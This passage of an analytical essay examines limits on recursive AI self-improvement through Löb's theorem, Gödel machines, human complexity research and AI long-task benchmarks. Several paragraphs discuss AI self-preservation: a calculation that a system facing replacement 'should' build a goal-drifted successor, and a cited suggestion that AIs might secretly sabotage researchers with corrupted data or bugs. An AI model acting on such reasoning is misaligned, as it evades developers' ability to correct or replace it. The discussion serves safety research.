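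A system could also test changes on a sealed copy, keep a backup, and delete any version whose goals had drifted. This would work as long as the system could detect the drift. A successor with different goals would have no reason to restore the old version once it was in control.

The most serious difficulty is that understanding a danger doesn't always lead a system to avoid it. Salib counts GPT-4's ability to explain the risk as evidence that AIs can recognise it. But language models that can explain it also write code for the companies that are training their replacements. They may have no stable goals to protect, or their training to follow instructions may matter more. Salib excludes AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals, because his argument is about systems that act rationally to achieve goals. But if such tools can do most AI research, self-improvement could continue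 without the kind of agent he describes.

### The Gödel machine

A cautious system could refuse to change itself without a proof that the change would help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical design that does this:

1. The initial program has one part that works on the task and another that searches for proofs.
2. It contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about the environment, and how to measure success.
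3. The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it immediately would bring more expected success than leaving the program as it is.
4. When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new code, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its program as it is, it can still find a better change later, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its measure of success.

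A Gödel machine has to ignore any change it can't prove would help, whether because its axioms are too weak or the proof would take too long. Programmers improve software every day without proofs, by making a change and measuring what happens. This counts against Schmidhuber's view that the limit shouldn't worry us because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". To prove that a change to a neural network would help, the machine would need to work out how billions of parameters would affect the network's behavior in a world that nobody can describe completely with axioms. It might never find such a proof, and so never change the network. Later programs named after the Gödel machine mostly use tests instead of proofs.

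### Löb's theorem

Proof also has a logical problem when the successor is smarter. The maker can't predict everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe the moves were aimed at winning.

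Suppose the maker acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a formal system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof that includes basic arithmetic. The successor follows the same rule and also uses T, but finds proofs faster. The maker might try to approve it as follows:

1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

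The maker can prove the first step by examining the successor's code. The second step is the problem because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: for any statement S, if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then S is true". If T proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, and so it could prove S. T can therefore show that if it proves L, it also proves S. Now suppose T can also show that if it proves S, S is true. Then T can show that if it proves L, S is true. This is what L means, so T has proved L, and it can then prove S.

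If T, the formal theory the maker uses for its proofs, could prove its own reliability for every statement, including "0 = 1", then T would prove that 0 = 1. So T can't prove its own reliability for every statement unless it is inconsistent. The maker would instead have to prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe, which it can't do if the successor is smarter.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied the problem that became known as the Löbian obstacle. They looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which would then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that in one formal model, a simple agent can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

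An agent that reasons in this way can't approve even an exact copy of itself, so the problem doesn't depend on how complex the successor is.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker logic than its maker's. T can't prove its own reliability, but a stronger system can prove T's. A designer can start with T and add an axiom that whatever T proves is true, then add another axiom that whatever this new system proves is true, and so on a thousand times. An agent that uses the final system can approve a successor that uses the one before it. This allows a thousand generations before the series has to stop.

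Another idea is to let agents trust their own proofs anyway, but this can lead to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point, and may wait only if it can prove that a later version will press it. The agent reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. It trusts that proof, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. An agent therefore needs enough trust to approve a safe successor, but not so much that it can convince itself of something false.

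A comment on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* proposes that the maker require its successor to demand proofs in T and to pass the same requirement on to its own successor. This is easy to check, but no successor could ever improve its logic, and the commenter asks whether that drawback is too severe. The maker must also assume, without proof, that T is reliable. People do the same when they rely on ordinary arithmetic, so this may be acceptable for an agent that doesn't insist on proving everything.

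In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin suggests requiring a proof for every change a program makes to itself, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. This is most practical for precise properties, such as never deleting a certain file. Nobody has defined "shares my goals" precisely enough to use in a proof.

The remaining option is for an AI to settle for high confidence in its successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, but reasoning can be reliable without proof. People trust colleagues and calculators because of their past performance, and an AI could likewise test a successor and accept it if it almost never failed. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the AI no longer needs to prove that the successor's reasoning is always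 correct.

Small risks add up over generations, though. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing the original goals, the chance that they survive a hundred generations is only 37%. A maker that runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failures can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but the tests have to measure the right thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between how well AI coding agents score on programming tests and how much potential they have to improve themselves further. An AI that always chose the successor with the best score might miss the one with the most potential to improve.

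### Can a system certify its own generality?

*The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) identifies another limit on what a system can know about itself or its successor. It defines general intelligence only relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a standard of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Whether an agent meets this definition depends only on its behaviour, so the paper applies Rice's theorem and concludes that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent is generally intelligent. This includes any program an agent runs on itself. The paper therefore calls self-improvement that relies on such certification "ill-posed".

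The result doesn't rule out an agent certifying one particular successor. Rice's theorem also concerns programs in general, with no limit on their running time, and the paper doesn't explain why it should still hold for agents with fixed budgets. A self-improving system only needs good evidence that its successor is better at the tasks that matter and has the right goals. It doesn't need to certify that it is generally intelligent.

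The paper's results about changing tasks are more relevant in practice. Suppose a successor must succeed at 95% of its tasks and passes every test. If it always fails at a kind of task that makes up 6% of those it later faces, it falls below the standard. Ten tests drawn at random from these later tasks would miss the problem 54% of the time, and a hundred would miss it only 0.2% of the time. But if the tests include only the old tasks, even a million won't reveal it. A system that improves itself is especially likely to have this problem, since its successors will be able to attempt tasks that it couldn't.

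### Developers and competitors

A system's preferences may matter little if people decide whether to build its successor. In the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*, a commenter argues that if AIs become smart enough to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and that this has already started in some ways. Developers can also retrain a model that refuses to help, or use a different one.

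Salib recognises that competition drives people to develop AI despite the risks, but thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because there might be only a few capable ones at first and they could show each other their code. This idea has some theoretical support. Programs that can prove things about each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The proof of this result uses a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. But if AIs can't interpret a neural network well enough to know a successor's goals, they will find it just as hard to read each other's intentions.

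Salib also suggests that AIs might secretly hold back human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. This would be risky for the AIs, because developers who found out would have strong reason to replace them.

The threat of replacement also weakens the case for standing still. Let r be the chance that developers will replace a system with one that has unrelated goals if it doesn't improve itself, and suppose that improving itself would prevent this. The condition for building a successor becomes

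(1 − q) × p′ > (1 − r) × p

If r is 60%, a system should accept a 30% risk that its successor will have different goals, even if the successor would be no better at achieving the original goal. A system that would otherwise prefer to stay as it is therefore has a reason to expand.

Competition also favours systems that expand. If nine systems out of ten refuse to improve themselves and the tenth does so, the most capable system a few generations later will probably be a descendant of the tenth. Caution would stop expansion only if almost all AI systems were cautious or the cautious ones could restrain the others.

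## How people and organisations handle complexity

The argument for a limit relies on the assumption that people can manage only so much complexity. Psychologists have tried to measure this limit, and the results are strikingly low for one person working without notes or tools. Yet people have built airliners and power grids that none of them understands completely. They have ways of getting past the limits of a single mind, so the argument depends on how far those methods go and what drawbacks they have.

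### What one person can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that short-term memory holds about seven items. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that the real limit is three to five, with an average of about four. It can look higher because people group items into "chunks", which Cowan defines as collections of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other chunks in use. For example, someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in the letters *fbicbsibmirs* can remember them as four chunks instead of twelve separate letters.

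To find the limit, an experimenter therefore has to stop people from grouping. The experimenter can show more letters than anyone has time to rehearse, or have people repeat a single word aloud during the test. In a 2009 experiment, Zhijian Chen and Cowan used words that people had learned in pairs and words they had seen only on their own. People who kept saying "the" during the test remembered about three units, whether a unit was one word or a learned pair.

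Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that short-term memory is limited by time rather than by the number of items, and that each kind of material has its own limit. These views differ mostly on what causes the limit, and nobody expects an ordinary person to be able to report forty unrelated letters after a glance.

Relating things is harder than remembering them. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, gave 30 people bar charts of invented data on everyday topics and asked them to choose the wording that matched each chart. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. In a three-way interaction, that difference between carrot and chocolate would also depend on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing. Every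 variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed 8 bars, a four-way one 16 and a five-way one 32.

The participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who already knew how to read such data. The experimenters compared one four-way problem with two three-way problems to keep the amount of reading about equal. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three variables to four, and at five the participants did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process at most about four interacting variables. According to the University of Queensland (2005), an overloaded worker may simplify a task and make the wrong decision as a result.

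This was a small study of one kind of problem, but its participants should have been unusually good at it. The limit applies to grasping the whole interaction at once. Someone with a pencil can instead work in steps, subtracting the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs to get 8, and so on. After 31 subtractions, one number remains, which is the size of the five-way interaction, and the person never has to think about more than two numbers at a time.

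### Mismanaging systems with delays

People also do badly at controlling systems that respond slowly. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied the "beer game", in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain and waits at least three simulated weeks for delivery. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees customer demand, which changes only once, from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week.

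Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players, ranging from MIT undergraduates to senior executives. He discarded the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. In these, the brewery's orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Players ran out of beer and built up large backlogs, then received far more than they needed. On average, a team's costs were ten times a benchmark that Sterman calculated.

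He found that a simple rule explained most of their orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − w × beer on the way)

Here *a* is how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and *w* is how much of the beer already on order the player takes into account. The best value of *w* is 1, but the players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 were above two-thirds. Sterman compares overlooking pending orders to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. Most players blamed the swings on customer demand, which was almost perfectly steady.

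The benchmark came from the same rule with better numbers, and used no information that the players lacked. So the system wasn't beyond the players' ability in the sense that the argument for a limit requires. A short rule would have controlled it at a tenth of the cost, but the players didn't know that rule and had little chance to discover it in one 90-minute session.

More information doesn't solve the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how customer demand would vary, and the swings still occurred. In another of Sterman's experiments, *Misperceptions of feedback in dynamic decision making*, people managed a simulated economy with complete information about its structure and history, and the great majority still caused costly booms and slumps. Practice seems to help more. Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly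 at the beer game when they played it repeatedly.

In the Lohhausen study (described in Dörner and Funke's *Complex Problem Solving*, 2017), the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had 48 students each act as mayor of a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables. The students governed for ten simulated years, which took ten hours. Under the pressure of complexity, people tend to act faster, take more risks, and form sweeping theories that they seldom test. Some jump from one issue to another without finishing any. The students' IQ scores did not predict how well they governed, but staying calm and being able to switch between analysis and a broader view did.

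### Does intelligence help people control complex systems?

The reply to the limit argument assumes that more capable minds can handle more complex systems, and the Lohhausen result counts against this. If more intelligent people manage complex systems no better than others do, there is less reason to expect greater intelligence to help a machine.

Most later studies did find a link between intelligence and the control of complex simulated systems. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43. If both scores follow a bell curve, the person with the higher intelligence score in a randomly chosen pair will control the system better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

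The correlation depends heavily on the kind of simulation. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020), in *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, describe two well-known ones. In Tailorshop, people run a clothing company for twelve simulated months. In MicroDYN, they spend about five minutes on each of several small systems, for example working out how different training methods affect a handball team. Stadler and colleagues found the strongest correlation, 0.72 after correcting for measurement error, in tests that use a series of systems, as MicroDYN does.

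Dörner and Funke object that these small systems are hardly complex, because a few simple equations describe each one. A short puzzle about which input affects which output resembles an intelligence test, so a high correlation between the two is unsurprising. A less damaging explanation is that one long simulation is an unreliable test. An early mistake or a lucky guess can decide the whole result, whereas luck tends to average out over a dozen short systems. *The Impact of Symmetry* attributes the low correlations in early simulations to design flaws and poor reliability. Nobody has settled how strong the correlation would be in a reliable test with as many variables as Lohhausen.

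In *g, Jobs, and Life*, a review of research on the general factor that people's scores on different mental tests have in common (*g*), Gottfredson (2001) reports that *g* predicts performance in all kinds of jobs, but matters more as jobs become more complex. The main evidence comes from John and Ronda Hunter's analysis of hundreds of American studies. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, give the Hunters' correlations between mental ability and job performance as 0.39 for jobs of low complexity, 0.50 for medium and 0.56 for high. When Salgado and Moscoso analysed 467 technical reports on the same test battery, they got slightly lower correlations, but again found that complexity affected them.

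These numbers are controversial. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) points out that the raw correlations were only about 0.2 to 0.3, and that statistical corrections roughly doubled them. Most studies also measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which can be a poor guide. In one analysis of salespeople, test scores correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with actual sales. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett and colleagues, 2023) used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 workers, and found a corrected correlation of 0.22.

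Defending the tests, *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that an earlier and similarly low estimate by Sackett's group mixed jobs of different complexity, which could hide a strong effect in the most complex ones. The debate continued in 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues restated the case for testing in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. The disagreement is mostly about how large the correlations are, and a smaller average correlation is compatible with a difference between simple and complex jobs.

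### From people to other minds

All this is evidence that, within the range of human intelligence, more able people can manage more complexity. It is much less useful for predicting what happens beyond that range.

A correlation between intelligence and the ability to control complex systems has no units, so it doesn't show how much more complexity smarter people can handle. If the average person in a study can control a system of 10 variables, the correlation could be the same whether the best person can control 11 or 1,000. But the two results would have very different implications for self-improvement, which depends on how fast the limit on manageable complexity rises with intelligence.

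Extrapolation is also risky when everyone in the sample is so similar. Height correlates very strongly with how high people can reach, but a person ten times as tall could not reach ten times as high. They would weigh about a thousand times as much, on bones only a hundred times as strong, and would collapse. Minds could have a similar limit, although nobody has found what would impose it.

The extrapolation could just as easily be too pessimistic. People differ in intelligence, but their brains have nearly the same size and layout. If the four-chunk limit comes from that layout, studying more intelligent people won't show what a mind with room for four hundred chunks could do. Halford's experiment hints that it does, since even his highly educated participants could not cope with five variables. A machine with a different layout wouldn't necessarily have the same limit.

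### Chunks and notation

People get round their small working memories partly by grouping items into bigger chunks. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds each to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. With positions from real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master got about 16 right on the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others. The master's memory was apparently no larger than theirs, but the master could remember a familiar group of pieces as a single chunk.

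That experiment had only three participants. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon combined later studies and found that masters have a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. This advantage is far smaller than with positions from real games.

In an experiment by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), chunking raised the memory span of the only participant more than tenfold, but only for digits. The participant, a student and keen runner, could at first repeat about seven random digits. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. He turned groups of digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the world record for the mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six.

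Notation reduces how much people have to keep in mind. Few people can multiply 4,738 by 2,916 in their heads, because they lose track of the intermediate results. On paper, they only have to multiply two digits at a time and remember what to carry, because everything else is written down. Algebra, musical scores, circuit diagrams and programming languages help in a similar way, and people can learn them from others even if they could never have invented them.

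### The two watchmakers

Dividing a system into modules lets people handle still more complexity. Simon's 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity" gives the classic illustration. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, each make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only the unit he is working on.

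Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043

So he succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora has to finish 111 units per watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), but each takes only ten steps, so he completes about 90% (0.99¹⁰) of those he starts.

The average number of steps needed to get n in a row without an interruption is

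(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

On average, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to complete a watch of 1,000 parts. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each unit, or about 1,170 for all 111 units, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long per watch. Simon's rougher arithmetic gave about 4,000 times, because it counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them succeed and take ten.

The difference matters more as the watches become more complex. For a watch of 2,000 parts, Hora needs about twice as many steps as before, while Tempus needs 23,000 times as many. Tempus therefore has something very close to a complexity ceiling, and Hora does not, even though they are equally skilled and the telephone interrupts them equally often.

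This works only if the system divides into parts that are stable on their own. Simon thought most complex systems in nature do, because others would rarely have had time to form. He called systems that divide this way "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions inside each part are much stronger than those between parts. With their "complexity brake", Allen and Greaves in effect argue that the brain is less decomposable than Simon would expect.

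Where a designer draws the boundaries also matters. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing up a small program that produced an alphabetical index. In the first version, each module carried out one step of the processing, while in the second, each module hid from the others one design decision that might later change. Both worked, but changing how the program stored its text affected every module in the first version and only one in the second. Modularity greatly reduces what an agent needs to hold in mind at once, but finding a good division still requires some understanding of the whole system.

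### The cost of working together

An organisation applies the same idea to people. Each member understands one part, and between them they can build what none of them could represent alone. Hall used the scientific community as his best example of learning without a visible limit. But the members have to communicate, and Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) why this gets expensive. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has

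n(n − 1) / 2

links. Ten people have 45 links, 50 have 1,225, and 1,000 have 499,500. New members also take up the time of the people who train them. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone works 40 hours a week and each pair of team members spends half an hour of that time talking to each other. A team of n people then has n × (40 − (n − 1)/2) hours left for other work. The total peaks at 820 hours with about 40 people. A team of 80 would have only 40 hours left, because its members would spend nearly all their time talking. But if the 80 people form eight teams of ten, and only the eight team leaders talk to other teams, they have 2,812 hours left.

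Brooks's formula therefore implies a limit on the size of a group in which everyone must talk to everyone, but in an organisation that can divide its work well, the effort spent on communication grows roughly in proportion to size. For this reason, Brooks recommended small teams built around one chief programmer.

Real organisations are somewhere in between. In 2016 Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer analysed 58 open-source software projects with more than 30,000 developers. Output per developer fell as teams grew, which was probably related to how quickly the number of people editing the same files increased. An earlier study had reported that larger open-source teams were more productive per person, so the size of the effect is less certain than Brooks's formula suggests.

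### Software that keeps growing

The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how large programs change after release, starting with OS/360. In 1974 he proposed that a program in use must keep changing or become less and less satisfactory, and that its complexity rises as it changes unless somebody works to reduce it. Each change tends to add connections that weren't part of the original design, and later programmers have to understand those too.

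Władysław Turski later proposed a formula for this, based on data from one commercial system. In his formula, the amount that programmers add in each release is inversely proportional to the square of the system's size. Size then grows as the cube root of the number of releases, so a system would need about 80 releases to double the size it had after 10. Growth becomes extremely slow but never stops completely.

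Linux, the open-source operating system kernel, didn't follow this pattern. In 2000, Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu examined 96 versions and found that it had been growing faster than linearly for years. More than half of the code was drivers, which each operate one kind of device and are largely independent of one another. A programmer can add a driver for a new printer without knowing how the driver for a network card works. Linux grew from about 10,000 lines of code in its first version, in 1991, to about 40 million by 2025.

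Lehman was partly right, because his second law allows for work that keeps complexity down. In a 2010 study of 810 versions of Linux, Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson found support for several of his laws. The average function had become less complex over time, but mainly because developers had added many small ones. Linux's growth also takes many people, with around 2,000 contributing to each release. Its history still rules out a fixed limit anywhere near the program sizes that programmers struggled with in the 1970s.

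### The burden of knowledge

New members of an organisation have to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) argued in "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'" that this takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Inventors can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and if they specialise they need larger teams. He found in American patent records that inventors' age at first patent was rising by more than half a year per decade, their teams were growing by about 17% per decade, and they were becoming less likely to switch fields.

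Similar trends appear in science. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) found that the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Jones estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors began active research at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and about 31 at the end. Ryan Hill, Jones and colleagues (2025) found from millions of papers and patents that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work has. This penalty has grown over the past five decades, as one would expect if each field takes more learning than it used to.

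In principle, the burden could halt progress, because if training took up a whole career, nobody would reach the frontier in time to advance it. But at the rate of increase in the patent data, training would not fill a 35-year career for about five centuries, and in that time people would presumably specialise further or find simpler theories and better ways to teach.

Every human researcher also has to start from nothing. Copying a trained program avoids repeating the training, but using a larger body of knowledge still takes more work.

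### How many researchers does steady progress take?

The study of computer chips that Thorstad cites comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), in which Bloom and colleagues also studied crops, medicine and the whole economy. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has not risen. They estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

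Ideas get harder to find at very different rates in different fields. The 18-fold rise in research effort on chips works out to about 15% more effort for each doubling in the number of transistors. By a similar estimate, each doubling of productivity in the whole economy requires between eight and nine times as much research effort. The claim that research in general is getting harder is therefore not enough to predict what will happen in a particular field, including AI research.

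Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund (2020) found the same kind of decline in China and Germany. But in "Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas", Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) question the explanation. Using 46 years of data on American companies, they found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents had declined. If they are right, some of the apparent fall in research productivity was not caused by research getting harder. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and companies may have become more willing to patent small ones.

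On Bloom's figures, the research effort needed to maintain the pace of progress doubles every 13 years, which makes it about 200 times as large after a century. Whether that growth can be sustained depends on the resources available. The United States has roughly 1.5 million researchers, so if the extra effort had to come from people alone, nearly the whole of its present population would have to do research. The number of researchers would stop keeping up well before that, and progress would then slow down but not stop.

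People have kept up with growing complexity so far because the population grew and because earlier discoveries made them rich enough to support more scientists. The second cause is a feedback loop, but it is slow because raising and educating a new researcher takes about 25 years.

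## Tests of AI systems on increasingly complex work

Researchers can look for a complexity ceiling in an AI model more easily than in a person. They can give it hundreds of tasks that differ only in size, repeat each one as often as they like, and give the same tasks to later models. If the model has a ceiling, its success rate should fall sharply beyond some size. If the reply to the limit argument is right, this size should increase as models become more capable.

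### Larger and larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known test of this kind. It used puzzles that can be enlarged one unit at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

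The Apple researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. On small puzzles the ordinary models did about as well or better, and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better. Both kinds failed every time beyond a certain size, which was larger for the reasoning models. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

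Many commentators took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on machine reasoning. Alex Lawsen disagreed in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which the AI model Claude Opus wrote. One of his objections was that the models had to list every move within about 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If each move takes ten tokens, that is enough for 12 disks but not 13. Some lists also ended early with a remark that the pattern continues. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked.

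He also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may stay together on a bank. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the experimenters counted every attempt as a failure.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests later in 2025. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could answer in stages. So a mistake in the experiment caused most of the River Crossing collapse, but the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was at least partly due to a real limit in the models.

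What the Tower of Hanoi measures is less clear. Lawsen argues that the length of a puzzle's solution is a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty, and Apple's own results support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. A few lines of code can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and each move depends only on where the disks are now. Adding disks therefore adds steps but hardly any structural complexity. A person who knew the method would find ten disks tedious rather than hard to understand, but would probably make a mistake in the 1,023 moves.

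### Small errors over many steps

Accuracy can collapse in this way even if a model is equally reliable at every step, just as a 1% chance of interruption per part kept the watchmaker Tempus from finishing his watches. If a model made each move with 99% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. On a graph, the model would seem to reach a limit at about eight disks.

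Akshit Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete n steps half the time when pⁿ = 0.5, which gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

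An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task ten times longer.

To test whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones had perfect accuracy on a single turn.

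But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier ones. Planting false totals in the record confirmed this by making later answers worse. Making ordinary models larger didn't solve this problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it. A reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best model, managed 432.

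In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab showed that a model too inaccurate to do a whole task alone can still be used to complete it. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each call gave the model only the method, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move. A program repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because those were more likely to be wrong.

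Suppose that a single answer is wrong 0.2% of the time, which is roughly what they measured, and that all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance that voting picks the right move is then

1 / (1 + (0.002 / 0.998)³) ≈ 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁹

Over a million moves, this gives a more than 99% chance of making no errors. A lead of only two votes would reduce that chance to about 1.5%. With one answer per move, the model would make about 2,100 mistakes. Voting takes about three answers per move, so the whole solution costs only about three times as much as one without voting.

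This is strong evidence that a system can complete far longer tasks than the model inside it could alone, for the same reason that modules help people. But the experimenters supplied the method and divided the task, and few tasks split into a million equally simple steps. Voting also works only when the right answer is the most common one. If the model chose the right move in some position only 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, voting would lower its chance of getting that move right to 23%.

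### Random and systematic errors

How far a system can get by repeating and checking its work therefore depends on whether its errors are random. Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They divided a model's error into bias, which is the same every time it tries a task, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

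incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

If the right answer is 10 and a model always gives 14, its incoherence is 0. If it gives 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its incoherence is 1. The average squared error is 16 in both cases.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but often no more coherent on hard ones, and sometimes less. The researchers concluded that failures of future AI on hard tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

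This conclusion needs care because incoherence is a ratio, the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, while a larger one has 1 for both. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the larger model has less of both kinds of error. A more incoherent model can therefore still be more dependable. Its remaining errors are also easier to remove, and the researchers found that averaging several attempts reduced incoherence. Averaging doesn't help with actions that can't be repeated, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

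Both kinds of error occur in software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if random slips were the only problem, it would have had roughly an even chance on every one of these tasks. More attempts alone may not help with the tasks it always failed, although it may have failed in a different way each time.

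### METR's task lengths

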